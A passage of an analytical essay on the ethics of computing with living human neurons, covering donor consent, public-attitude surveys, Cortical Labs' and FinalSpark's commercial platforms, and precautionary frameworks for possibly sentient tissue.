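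That reasoning does not excuse keeping the profits secret. A donor who would gladly give cells to a university may not want to give them to a company for nothing, and the court in Moore's case thought a patient needs to know about such interests to decide. *Human brain organoid code of conduct* (Hoppe, Habib and colleagues, 2023) mentions another benefit donors might want, hearing about medical findings from their own cells. A company could offer this only if it kept a link to the donor, and the same link would let it ask for consent again when it thought of a new use for the cells.

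## What surveys of donors and the public have found

A signed consent form shows what a donor allowed, but not how she would have answered questions she was never asked. Researchers have begun to put such questions to patients, past donors and the public. Kataoka, Koike and Sawai (2025) surveyed 326 people in Japan for *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research*, the first quantitative survey about donating cells for brain organoids.

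### The Japanese survey

The team ran the survey online on 8 December 2022 through Lancers, a website where people do small paid jobs, and paid each participant 500 yen. They received 353 responses and dropped 27 that might have come from people answering twice. Participants read a short introduction to organoids, including the ethical concerns. They then answered questions about putting organoids into animals and people, followed by questions about donating cells. About 91% had not known about brain organoids before the survey.

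Survey participants were told that donors usually hear about a particular project and its risks before they decide. They were then asked whether they would give cells for brain organoid research. To represent broad consent, a later question asked whether they would donate to an institution where "researchers have the authority to determine how donated cells will be used", so that the cells might become brain organoids.

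| Answer | Donate for a project explained in advance | Donate to an institution that decides on the uses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 39 (12%) | 48 (15%) |
| It depends | 209 (64%) | 121 (37%) |
| No | 78 (24%) | 116 (36%) |
| Don't know | Not offered | 41 (13%) |

Of the 116 people who refused broad consent, 74 gave reasons, and some gave several. Thirty-four wanted to know what the research was and what it was for. Twenty-two felt uncomfortable not knowing what would happen to their cells, and 19 did not want to leave the decision to researchers. Fourteen feared unethical uses, seven distrusted the researchers or the institution, and only four mentioned risks to themselves. Among those who said it would depend, 64 gave reasons. They also asked most often for an explanation, followed by researchers they could trust and a limit on the purpose, usually to medicine.

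Willingness to donate depended heavily on the purpose. About 70% would give cells for research on a brain disease of their own and 68% for developing treatments, but only 42% for a better understanding of the brain. Only 34 people rejected every purpose listed, so at least 44 of the 78 who had said they would not donate accepted one or more. Some people who refuse a general request apparently agree once they hear what the cells are for.

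### How much the 36% shows

Kataoka and colleagues tentatively conclude that consent for each project would be more appropriate in Japan for now. Kataoka had already argued for this on philosophical grounds. The survey supports the weaker claim that many people want to know about brain organoids before they donate. It cannot show that organoids put them off broad consent, because it had no comparison group that answered the same question without any mention of organoids. The team cites another Japanese survey in which only 24% of people preferred broad consent for biobanks in general.

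The wording probably lowered support too. The question left the decision to researchers and did not mention an ethics committee, so it is unsurprising that 19 people objected to researchers deciding. The table also doesn't show that broad consent caused refusals to rise from 24% to 36%, because the two questions offered different answer options. More people gave an outright yes to broad consent than to a project explained in advance, which would be odd if the answers were directly comparable.

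The team told respondents that they would not have to give any blood. This could have raised or lowered the share who agreed, because agreeing is easier when no blood will be drawn, but refusing is also easier on a website than in front of a doctor who is treating a parent. The sample was also unusual in that nobody was over 69, about 60% had a university degree, and people in their forties were the largest group.

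*Japanese public show major reservations to cell donation for human brain organoid*, Hiroshima University's press release about the survey, said that the public "overwhelmingly rejects" broad consent. It reported that nearly three-quarters expressed serious hesitation or refused, a figure that combines people who answered "it depends" with those who said no. Combining the "it depends" answers with the yes answers would instead suggest that just over half were open to broad consent, and neither summary would be fair.

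### Interviews with donors and patients

Interviews and group discussions involve too few people to give reliable percentages, but they let participants explain their views. *Human brain organoids and stakeholders' attitudes*, by Inarimori, Kataoka and colleagues, reviews 13 studies of attitudes to brain organoids, most of which used these methods. Two of the studies report on the same 326 Japanese participants, so the review covers fewer than 13 independent samples. All 13 studies found broad but qualified support for the research.

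In the United States, MacDuffie's team interviewed 67 people in 2023: 11 who had donated cells for brain organoid research and 56 parents of child donors. All 67 accepted broad consent for medical research. In workshops in Italy, Greece and Denmark, only seven of 51 people favoured broad consent without restrictions. Kataoka and colleagues suggest that the Americans came to see the practical value of broad consent during the interviews, and that having already donated made them more favourable. The American sample could not include people who had refused to donate.

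The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Someone could consistently accept broad consent for medicine, as the Americans did, and reject consent without limits, as the Europeans did. A company could not take either view as permission to put the cells in a commercial computer. The American donors also wanted updates on the research and a chance to decide again if it went beyond what they had agreed to.

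Parents in the American study often wanted researchers to ask for consent again, from the child, once the child became an adult. This is relevant to DishBrain, whose human cells came from newborn boys. If other parents feel the same way, a parent's permission may be enough to start a cell line but not to keep using it for decades.

Two earlier interview studies also suggest that people want the research explained to them. Haselager's team interviewed 26 or 28 people in the Netherlands (reviews differ on the number), who were keen to donate but wanted to know the purpose. The 60 patients and parents of patients Bollinger's team interviewed in the United States supported organoid research in general but were more cautious about brain organoids.

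The most detailed evidence on commercialization comes from de Groot, van Daal and colleagues (2025), in *The ethics and economics of organoid commercialization*. They held four online discussions with 19 Dutch patients. Ten had cystic fibrosis and imagined giving tissue for gut organoids, while nine had epilepsy, Parkinson's or Huntington's disease and imagined giving blood for brain organoids. The researchers described arrangements that differed in whether a university or a company led the work, whether donors received compensation and whether the results became public.

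The patients accepted that companies should make a profit, because they thought new drugs would not reach the market otherwise. They objected to excessive profit, though they struggled to say how much that was. They trusted universities and ethics committees far more than companies, and they worried about foreign firms working under different rules. Some pointed out that the longer a bank keeps cells, the more likely someone is to use them in a way the donor never intended. De Groot and colleagues found no substantial difference between the gut and brain groups, except that the people with Parkinson's and Huntington's felt a greater sense of urgency. Much of the unease about commerce may therefore have little to do with brains.

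### A felt connection between donor and organoid

John Evans's 2024 book *Disembodied Brains* combines a survey of 2,095 Americans with 35 in-depth interviews. Many participants felt that an organoid kept a special connection to the person whose cells it came from. *Japanese attitudes toward human brain organoid research* (Sawai, Koike and Kataoka, 2026) reports that 38% believed a donor and an organoid could share thoughts.

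This belief is mistaken, as is the fear that an organoid might keep a donor's memories. Some Japanese participants made a similar mistake when they wrote that an organoid's mind might mirror the donor's.

The belief still affects what a donor would object to. A woman who thinks that her organoid shares her thoughts may be horrified to hear that it is being used to play a shooting game, while someone who sees it as a lump of spare cells may be amused. Kataoka and colleagues argue that researchers asking for cells must respect even unfounded concerns, because donors should not contribute to research they find unacceptable. That seems right when a donor refuses, since she doesn't need a good reason. But researchers should correct the mistake before they ask for a decision, because a donor who agrees while believing that part of her mind will live on in a machine has not understood what she is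 agreeing to.

### From medicine to computing

No known survey asks people specifically about computing with human neurons. Inarimori and colleagues list none among their 13 studies, and Sawai and colleagues say that future research will need to cover it. Even the attitude study presented at the organoid intelligence programme's first workshop was a pilot project on patients' views of research aimed at clinical uses, according to *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community*.

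*U.S. public attitudes about human brain organoids* (Cate, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a survey on biocomputing, for which 2,030 American adults were questioned in September 2025. Participants first read a short description of organoids that mentioned transplants into mice, the hope of treating autism, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, and finally research on linking organoids to computers to make them "faster and more energy efficient". About 59% then supported research with brain organoids, 21% opposed it and 20% did neither. The 59% does not measure support for biocomputers, because participants could give only one answer covering both medical and computing research. The description also did not say that the benefits for computing remain unproven.

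| Use | What people answered |
|---|---|
| Research on brain diseases and treatments | 61% to 70% of 326 people in Japan would give cells, depending on the aim |
| Understanding the brain | 42% of the same people would give cells |
| Transplants into animals | A survey of 610 people found "slightly more negative attitudes" |
| Commerce | 84% of the Japanese participants were concerned; 51% of Americans supported industry funding and 25% opposed it |
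| Computing | No separate figures |

The figure for animals comes from a study by Tanibe's team, which *Beyond consciousness*, by Kataoka, Niikawa and colleagues, summarises. Participants worried about unnaturalness and about making animals more human. The rows of the table are not a ranking, because willingness to give cells, concern and support for funding are different things. In the Japanese survey, at least 94% agreed with using brain organoids for each listed research purpose, but only 12% would give their own cells unconditionally.

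Support for using neural tissue in computing would probably be lower than support for using it in medicine. Willingness to donate was about a third lower for research to understand the brain than for research to develop treatments, and building a faster computer is even less directly related to helping patients. The Dutch patients tolerated profit because companies produce drugs, a reason that does not apply to renting out neurons. In the American survey, 45% thought it unimportant to involve large technology companies in developing organoids, while 10% or less thought it unimportant to involve university and industry scientists.

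The Japanese survey may not reliably show what people think of biocomputing. It listed its purposes side by side, which may have encouraged people to rate some lower, and none of them was computing. Some people might like biocomputers because they could save electricity, or find them less troubling than a human organoid inside a mouse. Answers about organoids may also apply poorly to the flat cultures in most biocomputers, which look much less like a brain.

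Americans' support for organoid research differed widely between groups. It was 73% among Democrats and 45% among Republicans, and 78% among atheists and agnostics but 48% among non-Catholic Christians. A biobank can therefore infer little about a particular donor's wishes from the national average.

### How wording changes the answers

Few people have a settled opinion about organoids, so survey respondents form one from what the survey tells them. The nickname "mini-brain" may suggest to them that an organoid has thoughts. Sawai and colleagues note that the International Society for Stem Cell Research advises scientists to avoid words or pictures that suggest consciousness. The press is less careful. For example, a University of Nottingham blog post quotes the headline "Scientists reveal plan to make computers out of brain", which ran above a picture of a brain being replaced by a computer.

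Such language plausibly changes people's answers, but these studies did not measure how much. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same tissue as a "mini-brain" to half the participants and as a cluster of neurons to the other half, then comparing their answers.

Asking people about a list of possible problems can also create some of the concern that a survey records. When Sawai and colleagues asked the Japanese participants about nine such problems, 84% were concerned that someone could create a clone of the cell donor. Scientists do not expect brain organoids to lead to this, but a participant who had first heard of organoids a few minutes earlier might reasonably assume that a university had a reason to ask about it. More participants worried about cloning than about consciousness, which concerned 75%. The most common concern was unanticipated risks, at 95%, but that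 option is so vague that it could include almost anything else on the list.

Survey results about consciousness are especially inconsistent. Ota's team asked 357 English speakers what people could permissibly do to imaginary organoids that could see or feel pain, and both abilities affected their judgements. Inarimori and colleagues report that about a quarter of participants failed the comprehension checks and that the team excluded them. Evans, by contrast, found that support for the research did not depend on how conscious the organoid was supposed to be. People may care about pain when a researcher asks about it and otherwise judge the research by their general views of science and nature.

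Better information might help, but probably less than scientists hope. The Japanese participants averaged 7.7 on a ten-question test. Those with higher scores were slightly more likely to support the research, but the correlations were only about 0.14 to 0.16, so scores accounted for just 2% or 3% of the differences in support. They were also slightly more worried about consciousness. Explaining organoids better may therefore correct mistakes without making people less worried.

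### What surveys can and cannot settle

Surveys are good evidence about what donors want to know. People in several countries, questioned in different ways, asked what their cells would be used for and cared whether someone they trusted was in charge. A biobank that said nothing about computing would be withholding the kind of information that people say they want. The surveys also suggest that people would lose trust in an institution that hid uses of their cells, made large profits or passed cells to companies abroad without their knowledge.

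No survey can show whether tissue is sentient. The 38% of Americans who thought that donors and organoids could share thoughts did not base this on observations of the tissue, and the belief would be no better evidence of sentience if 90% held it.

A survey also cannot show that a use is right. About a fifth of the Japanese participants were not concerned about organoids that could feel pain, but their lack of concern would not make it acceptable to hurt one. Majority support for biocomputers could make them politically easier to permit, and majority opposition might be a good reason for a public funder to spend its money elsewhere, but neither would answer the moral arguments.

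An objection can matter for consent even if few donors share it, because each donor decides only about her own cells. If just one in twenty donors objected to having their cells used for computing, that would be a good reason to mention this use on the consent form, even though it would not be enough to justify a ban.

A survey about computing would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give different groups the same description of a neural culture and change only its use, from testing an epilepsy drug to controlling a robot or playing a game for paying customers. They could also vary whether a university or a company owned the machine. Some of the people surveyed could be real donors, questioned as they gave blood. The survey would need to be repeated in several countries. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says that nobody has yet studied the British public's views on neural organoids,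 and warns that findings from elsewhere may not apply in Britain.

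## How living neurons are sold, rented and discarded

Two companies sell access to human neurons for computing. Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, sells a machine called the CL1 and rents out others over the internet. The Swiss company FinalSpark rents out organoids. Both businesses are small and their prices have changed quickly, so many of the figures in circulation are out of date.

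### The CL1 and its data centres

The CL1 holds a flat culture of neurons on 59 electrodes. Its life-support system controls temperature and gases and filters out waste. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* gives a price of about $35,000, or $20,000 each for customers who buy a rack, and reports that the company began shipping the first 115 in 2025. According to *Biocomputing*, customers can buy the machine and grow their own cells for it, work remotely on cells the company keeps, or pay the company to run a whole experiment.

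Renting living neurons has become more expensive. TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells* gave a price of $300 a week, or about $1,300 a month, in 2025. By August 2026 the price was $2,200 a month, according to The Straits Times' *Forget silicon chip servers, Singapore’s newest data centre needs to be fed*. The 2026 price is about half of what large cloud companies charge for a high-end AI chip.

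In March 2026 Cortical Labs opened what it calls a biological data centre in Melbourne. It has 120 CL1s and about 20 paying customers. A second site, at the National University of Singapore, started running 20 units on 16 July for the partners' own research. Cortical Labs and its partner DayOne, a data centre operator, plan to have up to 1,000 units there if regulators approve and the safety and energy tests go well.

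Reports differ on how many neurons each machine contains. The Straits Times says at least 200,000, while IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 16 million for the Singapore rack, or 800,000 per unit. The larger figure may count the cells that technicians put in and the smaller one those that survive, or the larger figure may come from confusing the CL1 with DishBrain, which used about 800,000. At 200,000 each, the Melbourne machines would hold 24 million neurons in 120 separate dishes.

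### FinalSpark's organoids

FinalSpark's organoids are about half a millimetre wide, and each sits on eight electrodes. Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons* reported in about 2024 that access cost $500 a month and that the company had 2,000 to 3,000 organoids in house. By May 2026, FinalSpark's *Instant access to human neurons* listed a starting price of $1,000 a month for universities, plus a $1,000 set-up fee, with free access for selected projects and individual quotes for industry. The organoid count is as old as the $500 price and may also be out of date.

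Each subscription covers four organoids, which a customer can share with others or use exclusively. Customers write ordinary code to stimulate the tissue and record its responses. FinalSpark has also connected the platform to a large language model that can run experiments for customers without a person choosing each pulse.

### The working life of one culture

The table compares what the companies' product pages and press reports say about each stage.

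| Stage | Cortical Labs | FinalSpark |
|---|---|---|
| Cell source | Donated blood | Skin cells from anonymous donors, bought as stem cells from a clinic in Japan |
| Growth | Neurons grow on the chip; time not given | Up to several months |
| Feeding | Every one to three days | Not described |
| Hours of stimulation | Not described | Available at all hours; actual use not described |
| Working life | Up to six months advertised | Up to four months |
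| Failure | Not described | 1,000 to 2,000 recorded deaths in five years |
| Disposal | Not described | Not described |
| Replacement | New tubing every five to six months | The team looks for the cause and starts again |

Staff may now have to tend the cells less often. Hon Weng Chong, the head of Cortical Labs, said in March 2026 that staff removed the fluid every 24 hours (Landymore, *Staff at New Data Center Powered by Human Brain Cells*). In Singapore, technicians now feed the cells every three days with sugar, micronutrients and chemicals that control acidity.

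The most important gap for welfare is how much stimulation the cells receive. A CL1 rented for $2,200 a month costs about $3 an hour, and a customer who has paid for the month has an incentive to use it as much as possible. If the cells could tolerate it, a month of continuous use would equal about 2,200 DishBrain sessions of 20 minutes. The main DishBrain experiment had 399 sessions, spread over many cultures. When several customers share an organoid, none of them knows how much stimulation it gets in total, so only the company could set a sensible limit.

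The cells' lifespan is also uncertain. Cortical Labs advertises "up to 6 months", but Chong told Information Age's *This Melbourne data centre runs on human brain cells* that the company had kept cells alive for 500 days "with no issues". The longer figure may be a laboratory record, and a customer would want the average. The earlier Scientific American report gave an average of about 100 days for FinalSpark's organoids. The BBC's *Scientists grow mini human brains to power computers* gave a maximum of four months in October 2025, which suggests little improvement.

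FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan told the BBC that the company had recorded 1,000 or 2,000 organoid deaths in five years. The true number was probably much higher. Keeping a stock of 2,000 to 3,000 organoids that each live for 100 days means replacing 20 to 30 a day, or at least 7,000 a year. The recorded figure may be lower than this rate implies because most of FinalSpark's organoids were not on electrodes when they died, or because the company had that many only briefly.

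These figures measure how much tissue the business uses up, not whether dying is bad for the tissue. Jordan described a few organoids whose activity rose very quickly in their last minutes or seconds, which the BBC compared to the surge of brain activity in some dying people. A loss of energy could explain the rise more simply. Neurons use energy to maintain an electrical charge, and when the energy runs out they can lose that charge and fire in a burst, whether or not the tissue feels anything. Jordan said the deaths were sad because the team had to stop the experiment and start again.

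Laboratories usually kill human cell cultures with bleach or high-pressure steam before throwing them away, and presumably most used neurons are destroyed the same way. Customers who buy a CL1 from Cortical Labs and grow the cells also dispose of them, so the company could not fully describe how the neurons are discarded even if it published its own procedure. If the tissue cannot feel, the method matters only for safety and perhaps to some of the people who donated the cells.

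### What customers use the neurons for

Cortical Labs describes its technology as "available to anyone" and invites visitors to sign up for its cloud service, while FinalSpark asks customers to apply. eeNews Europe's *Remote research platform uses human neurons for biocomputing* reports that FinalSpark gave nine institutions free access "for Research Use Only". That condition excludes very little, since weapons makers and game studios also do research.

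The Straits Times says only that the Melbourne customers include research arms of companies and universities that work on robotics and gaming. FinalSpark publishes comments from some of its users, including a group at the University of Bristol that tests robotic perception on the organoids and one at the University of Exeter that studies how to control changes in the organoids' connections. Myungson Chung of the company Hodoo mentions "Korea's first virtual baby simulation project" but doesn't explain what part the organoids played. Connecting human neurons to a simulated baby could mislead people badly, because a program could make the baby cry regardless of what the neurons were doing.

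A customer's purpose matters for the donor's consent. It also matters because, if the tissue could suffer, some purposes might justify the risk and others would not. A company can see the pulses that pass through its own machines, and it could refuse any above a certain strength. But it cannot tell from the pulses what they are for, because the same pattern could represent a ball in Pong, a fault in a computer network or a target on a battlefield. To learn the purpose, the company has to ask the customer, and it needs some way to check the answer.

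Military use is a realistic possibility. Chong named drones as one of the markets for the CL1. *Brain organoid pioneers fear inflated claims about biocomputing could backfire*, a Lifeboat Foundation repost of an article from the health news site STAT, reports that the American defence research agency DARPA has helped fund organoid-based biocomputing. Neither fact shows that anyone has put neurons in a weapon. A culture would be awkward to use in a weapon because it needs feeding every few days, but a military laboratory could train one on site or rent one remotely.

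Most objections to autonomous weapons apply equally to those controlled by silicon chips, but living neurons add two problems. A donor who would be amused that neurons grown from their cells played the video game Doom might be horrified to have supplied part of a weapon. A culture's responses also drift from week to week, so a test it passed in May would be weak evidence of how it behaved in June. That would make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

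Entertainment is the opposite case, a harmless use with a trivial purpose. If there were a serious chance that the tissue could suffer, a video game would be about the weakest justification for using it.

### Incentives to build larger and longer-lived tissue

At $2,200 a month, a CL1 takes about 16 months to earn its list price, before the cost of staff or cells. If each culture lasts six months, the company needs three over that period, and each replacement takes work and destroys whatever the old culture had learned. A single culture that lasted 500 days would be enough. The company therefore has a strong reason to keep tissue alive longer.

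Neural organoids can live for years. The New York Times (2025) reports that the oldest in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard have reached seven years, and that the neurons in a five-year-old organoid resemble those of a child of about that age. The resemblance is between cells, not whole brains, but it suggests that tissue kept for years could mature as well as age, which might matter for sentience.

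Companies and engineers also want larger networks. FinalSpark (2023) writes on its home page of "replicating and surpassing nature's success". Feng Guo, who built Brainoware, has made phone-sized devices that each hold about six organoids linked by wires, and he hopes to house hundreds of clusters. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun, who works with him, told The New York Times that if anything is going to support consciousness, it will be something like a large array of organoids.

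Hyun thinks today's assembloids are too simple to suffer. He would be more concerned by memory and continuity of experience, because a more complex assembloid might remember pain signals and dread their return. Yet engineers would have a commercial incentive to add memory, since it is one of the improvements customers would most want. DishBrain's cultures seemed to forget between sessions what they had learned, which is a serious defect in a robot controller.

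Engineers may also start to design tissue specifically for computing. Rickie Patani, the neuroscientist who oversees the Singapore site, told The Straits Times that finding the best combination of cells could support large-scale manufacturing of cell types "purpose-built for data centre operations". Designers could reduce the moral risk by leaving out whatever seemed most likely to support feeling. But customers pay for performance, so designers would probably do this only if it barely reduced performance or someone required it.

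Investment makes the problem harder. A laboratory that finds worrying signs in one organoid can stop an experiment, but a company renting out 1,000 machines would risk losing about $26 million a year in rent at the current price. That gives the company a strong reason to doubt the evidence or avoid looking for it. Companies can be honest despite this pressure, but it is a good argument for having someone outside the company look.

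### Trained cultures and neurons as merchandise

Suppose a robotics company rents a culture for four months and trains it to avoid obstacles. The company presumably owns its program and recordings, but the training is in the connections between the neurons, which nobody can copy and which are in the provider's rack. When the rental ends, the provider could keep the culture for that company, pass it to the next customer or throw it away. If the provider passed it on or threw it away, the robotics company would lose its work, and the next customer might get neurons that still responded to someone else's training.

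*Biocomputing* lists ownership and patents among the field's ethical issues. A contract can settle who pays for a culture and who may use it, but not what the owner may do to the culture. If a trained culture ever became a sentience candidate, the customer's property rights would need limits, as a dog owner's rights already do. For example, a customer might want to destroy a culture to protect a trade secret, an ordinary business decision that could then conflict with the tissue's interests.

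The usual arguments against selling organs do not apply very well to human neurons, though some people object to selling them at all. A person who sells a kidney gives up something valuable and may do it out of desperation, while a blood donor loses almost nothing. Laboratory suppliers have also sold human cell lines, including HeLa, for decades.

The way companies and journalists present living neurons may be new. TechRadar's headline compares the price of a week with human brain cells to the price of a games console. Cortical Labs describes its neurons as "raised in a simulation" and "born on a silicon chip". Such phrases can make the cells sound like both children and gadgets. This language might offend a donor who thought of her blood as a gift to patients, though it does not harm the tissue.

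Cortical Labs also advertises the CL1 as "ethically superior" to animal testing. The claim is reasonable when a culture replaces a rat in a drug study, but it does not support uses such as playing Doom or network security.

### Ethics advice and outside checks

*Biocomputing* reports that Cortical Labs and FinalSpark are "actively working with bioethicists" to make sure people use their machines responsibly. It doesn't name the ethicists or say whether they can stop a project. Around 2024, Jordan told *Scientific American* that he was looking for philosophers and researchers to help FinalSpark answer ethical questions. Cortical Labs has a longer public record, since Kagan has written several papers with university ethicists. Those papers are about moral status and terminology, so readers can't use them to check what happens in the company's racks.

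Thomas Hartung's laboratory at Johns Hopkins has an ethicist sit in on all its meetings so that problems come up before an experiment starts. This is a clearer safeguard than occasional advice, but it works only if the laboratory listens, and outsiders have to take the laboratory's word that it does. In Singapore, university staff run the site, so people outside Cortical Labs at least see how technicians treat the cells. But the university is a partner in the project and shares an interest in its success.

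FinalSpark allows some independent checking. It streams its organoids' activity live and says it gives researchers free access to more than 30 terabytes of recordings. Scientists could use these to study how activity changes with age, or how often the burst before death occurs. The recordings would not show what customers were trying to do or how technicians disposed of the tissue. To check those, an auditor would need customer records and access to the laboratory. Even with all of this, the auditor could not tell how the organoids felt, if they felt anything, without a better test for sentience.

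### Whether hype could harm medical research

Many of the scientists who first developed brain organoids to study psychiatric and developmental disorders find the rise of biocomputing unwelcome, according to STAT. Sergiu Pașca, a neuroscientist at Stanford, told The New York Times that "the P.R. has gone way ahead of what's been done" and that it was "ludicrous" to attribute intelligence to cells in a dish. The newspaper also mentions Biological Black Box, a Baltimore start-up that claims to be building "a new computing life form".

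They fear that people who believe such claims will turn against all organoid research. The bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai and his colleagues have similarly warned that misunderstanding could lead the public to restrict or oppose the work unnecessarily, according to ASHBi (2023), a research institute at Kyoto University. Such opposition could deprive patients of treatments. Pașca's team used organoids to find a drug that corrects faulty wiring in Timothy syndrome, a rare and devastating cause of autism, and in late 2025 was preparing to test it in people. A broad ban prompted by talk of brains in server racks could stop the next project of this kind.

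The backlash is still a prediction. Most participants in the American survey supported brain organoid research just after reading about efforts to link organoids to computers, so the idea of biocomputing alone does not seem to put most people off. The survey does not show how they would react to a scandal, such as a donor learning that her neurons were used in a military project.

Kagan and Chong have also made more modest statements. Chong told Information Age that biocomputing is "not meant to replace traditional silicon", and he told The Straits Times that silicon is far better at the calculations behind large language models. Kagan said the cells play Doom like a beginner and "die a lot". In the dispute over "sentience", he and his colleagues denied overselling DishBrain. None of these remarks is a direct answer to Pașca, but they show that the company does not claim to have built an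 artificial brain.

Cortical Labs says on its home page that its neurons "taught themselves" to play Pong, although researchers designed the feedback that trained them. Chong has said that a CL1 uses less power than a handheld calculator, a claim that The Business Times' *Human brain cells run new data centres in Singapore, Melbourne* reported without comment. The company's own figure for the CL1 is 25 to 30 watts, while a pocket calculator needs well under one watt. FinalSpark promises on its home page AI growth "with no energy restrictions", which no computer can deliver.

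Exaggeration comes from journalism and research as well as from companies. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* refers to "living tissue that can feel pain", which goes well beyond the evidence for any present biocomputer. Stuff, a technology magazine, points out that the academic term "organoid intelligence" may suggest a parity with artificial intelligence that does not exist. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also criticises claims in medical research that organoids will produce treatments for brain disorders very soon.

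The energy claim would be the easiest to test. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, notes that the Singapore announcement promoted lower power use but gave no energy figures. Cortical Labs' own figure for a full rack is up to 1,000 watts, against more than 100,000 for some AI racks, but the comparison means little unless the two do the same work. Live Science's *New data center will be partially powered by human brain cells* found no evidence that biological systems can compete with ordinary chips at the tasks that dominate modern computing. Cortical Labs could answer its critics by running one useful task on both a CL1 and a cheap conventional chip and publishing the energy each used, including the energy needed to grow and feed the cells.

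## How to act while sentience is uncertain

A company that runs neural cultures has to decide now how long to keep the tissue, what signals to send it and when to stop, even though scientists have not agreed on a theory of consciousness. Philosophers have proposed rules for making such decisions, mostly with medical research in mind.

Two machines are useful for testing these rules. One is a flat culture playing Pong, much like those now for rent. The other is an imaginary assembloid of cortex, thalamus and brainstem that steers a robot, has cycles of sleep and waking, and lives for years.

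### Koplin and Savulescu's tiers

In 2019 the ethicists Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu proposed limits on organoid research that become stricter as an organoid's likely moral status rises. Research on an organoid that could not plausibly be conscious would be subject only to the ordinary rules for human biological material. An organoid that might be conscious would get some protection from suffering, and one that might have advanced mental abilities would get more.

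Koplin and Savulescu compare organoids with fetuses to decide when consciousness becomes plausible. Some estimates put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks of pregnancy and the start of pain at about 30, but Koplin and Savulescu set their threshold at 20 weeks because they cannot rule out consciousness that early. They compare the organoid's structure with that of the fetal brain, rather than comparing ages, so a two-year-old organoid might still fall below this threshold.

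Above the line, they would allow research only if it met six conditions:

- the purpose is important enough to outweigh the expected harm, including harm to the organoids
- tissue that is not conscious would not do
- researchers use as few organoids as the question requires
- the organoids have no greater capacity for suffering than the work requires
- the design of the study keeps suffering to a minimum
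- the organoids do not suffer severely for a long time, unless a critically important purpose requires it

Most guidance on this question comes from the ethics of animal research. Koplin and Savulescu reject a complete ban because absolute prohibitions on harm usually protect persons, beings with abilities such as self-awareness and rational choice. Societies already allow some harmful research on mice, which are conscious but not persons.

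Their strictest tier is the most relevant to biocomputers. They think advanced abilities are unlikely in isolated tissue but possible in tissue that interacts with its surroundings, for example through a robot. Researchers should screen such organoids for any abilities they could plausibly develop, including unintended ones, and meet the needs those abilities create. An organoid might need a more interesting environment or even company. If it became self-conscious, it could have hopes for the future, so even a painless death could harm it. When in doubt, researchers should overestimate an organoid's abilities and moral status, because overlooking a being's needs is worse than providing for needs it does not have.

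The Pong culture looks nothing like a fetal brain at 20 weeks, so it would get no special protection. The robot's assembloid would probably get some, and its engineers would have to screen it. Screening would be difficult because the tissue can only do what the decoder lets it do, so a failed test might reflect a limit of the software rather than the tissue. The engineers would also have to limit the tissue to the abilities its job required, even though customers would be paying for more ability.

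### Birch's framework

In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025), Birch replaces the question of whether a system is sentient with the question of whether it is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither.

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, counts a system as a sentience candidate if there is a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and the evidence is good enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. A system that falls short of this is an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and people already treat it in ways that might then call for precautions.

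It is reckless or negligent to expose a sentience candidate to a risk of suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate. The minimum duty Birch proposes is to avoid causing "gratuitous" suffering, meaning suffering that comes from an indefensible activity or inadequate precautions. It does not require preventing all suffering.

In addition to his brainstem rule, Birch suggests that if researchers create a type of organoid that is a sentience candidate, a temporary or indefinite ban on that type may be appropriate. If research on it continues, he proposes that a committee should weigh the harms against the benefits, as committees do for animal experiments.

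The assembloid in the robot would be a candidate under the brainstem rule, however small it was, but the Pong culture would not. Birch also gives a reason to doubt that the culture is a candidate at all: neuroscientists have experimented on small pieces of cortex for many years without anyone suggesting that the pieces might be sentient. The culture could still become an investigation priority if someone found evidence that training changed it in a relevant way.

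Birch's second requirement is harder to meet for tissue than for animals. A vet knows that hunger and broken bones are bad for a dog, but nobody knows whether unpredictable pulses would be worse for an assembloid than no stimulation. Koplin and Savulescu mention sensory deprivation as one way an organoid might suffer, so a company that switched off the pulses as a precaution could leave the tissue worse off.

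A stricter rule is to act as if organoids are conscious whenever treating them as non-conscious might harm them. Niikawa, Hayashi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Brain Organoids and Consciousness*, defend it partly because it lets researchers go straight to asking what kinds of experience an organoid could have. Anyone designing a precaution needs to answer that question. Browning and Veit (2023) welcome a similar rule proposed by Zilio and Lavazza. But without a threshold like Birch's, the rule might also cover the Pong culture, and then it is unclear why it wouldn't extend further.

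### Why precautions must be proportionate

Birch suggests that citizens' panels should judge precautions after hearing from experts and revisit their decisions when new evidence appears. He gives the panels four tests: whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how people handle similar risks.

A ban on all organoid research would be adequate, since it would remove the risk. But it would fail the test of necessity, because a ban on certain types of organoid would remove nearly as much risk. It would also be inconsistent in a country that allows experiments on rats, which are far more likely to suffer.

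Applying the standards of animal research consistently can also count against a biocomputer. An ethics committee might let a scientist hurt rats to study epilepsy, but it would be very unlikely to let a company hurt them to run a video game. If the tissue in a games machine were as likely to suffer as a rat, the company could not justify using it by pointing to medical research.

### An expected-harm calculation

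One way to decide how much precaution is proportionate is to estimate the expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cultures all year, and each receives 2,000 hours of unpredictable pulses, roughly what continuous play would produce at DishBrain's rate of misses. If the cultures suffer from the pulses at all, and an hour of pulses is a tenth as bad for a culture as an hour of moderate pain is for a rat, the yearly harm would equal 1,000 × 2,000 × 0.1, or 200,000 hours of moderate rat pain.

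The company could switch to a gentler signal, which would remove the risk but cost $10,000 a year in lost performance. Its ethics committee values preventing an hour of rat pain at $50.

| Probability that the cultures suffer | Expected harm per year, in hours of rat pain | Worth spending to prevent it | Switch to the gentler signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | $10,000 | Either choice is reasonable |
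| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | $1,000 | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | $100 | No |

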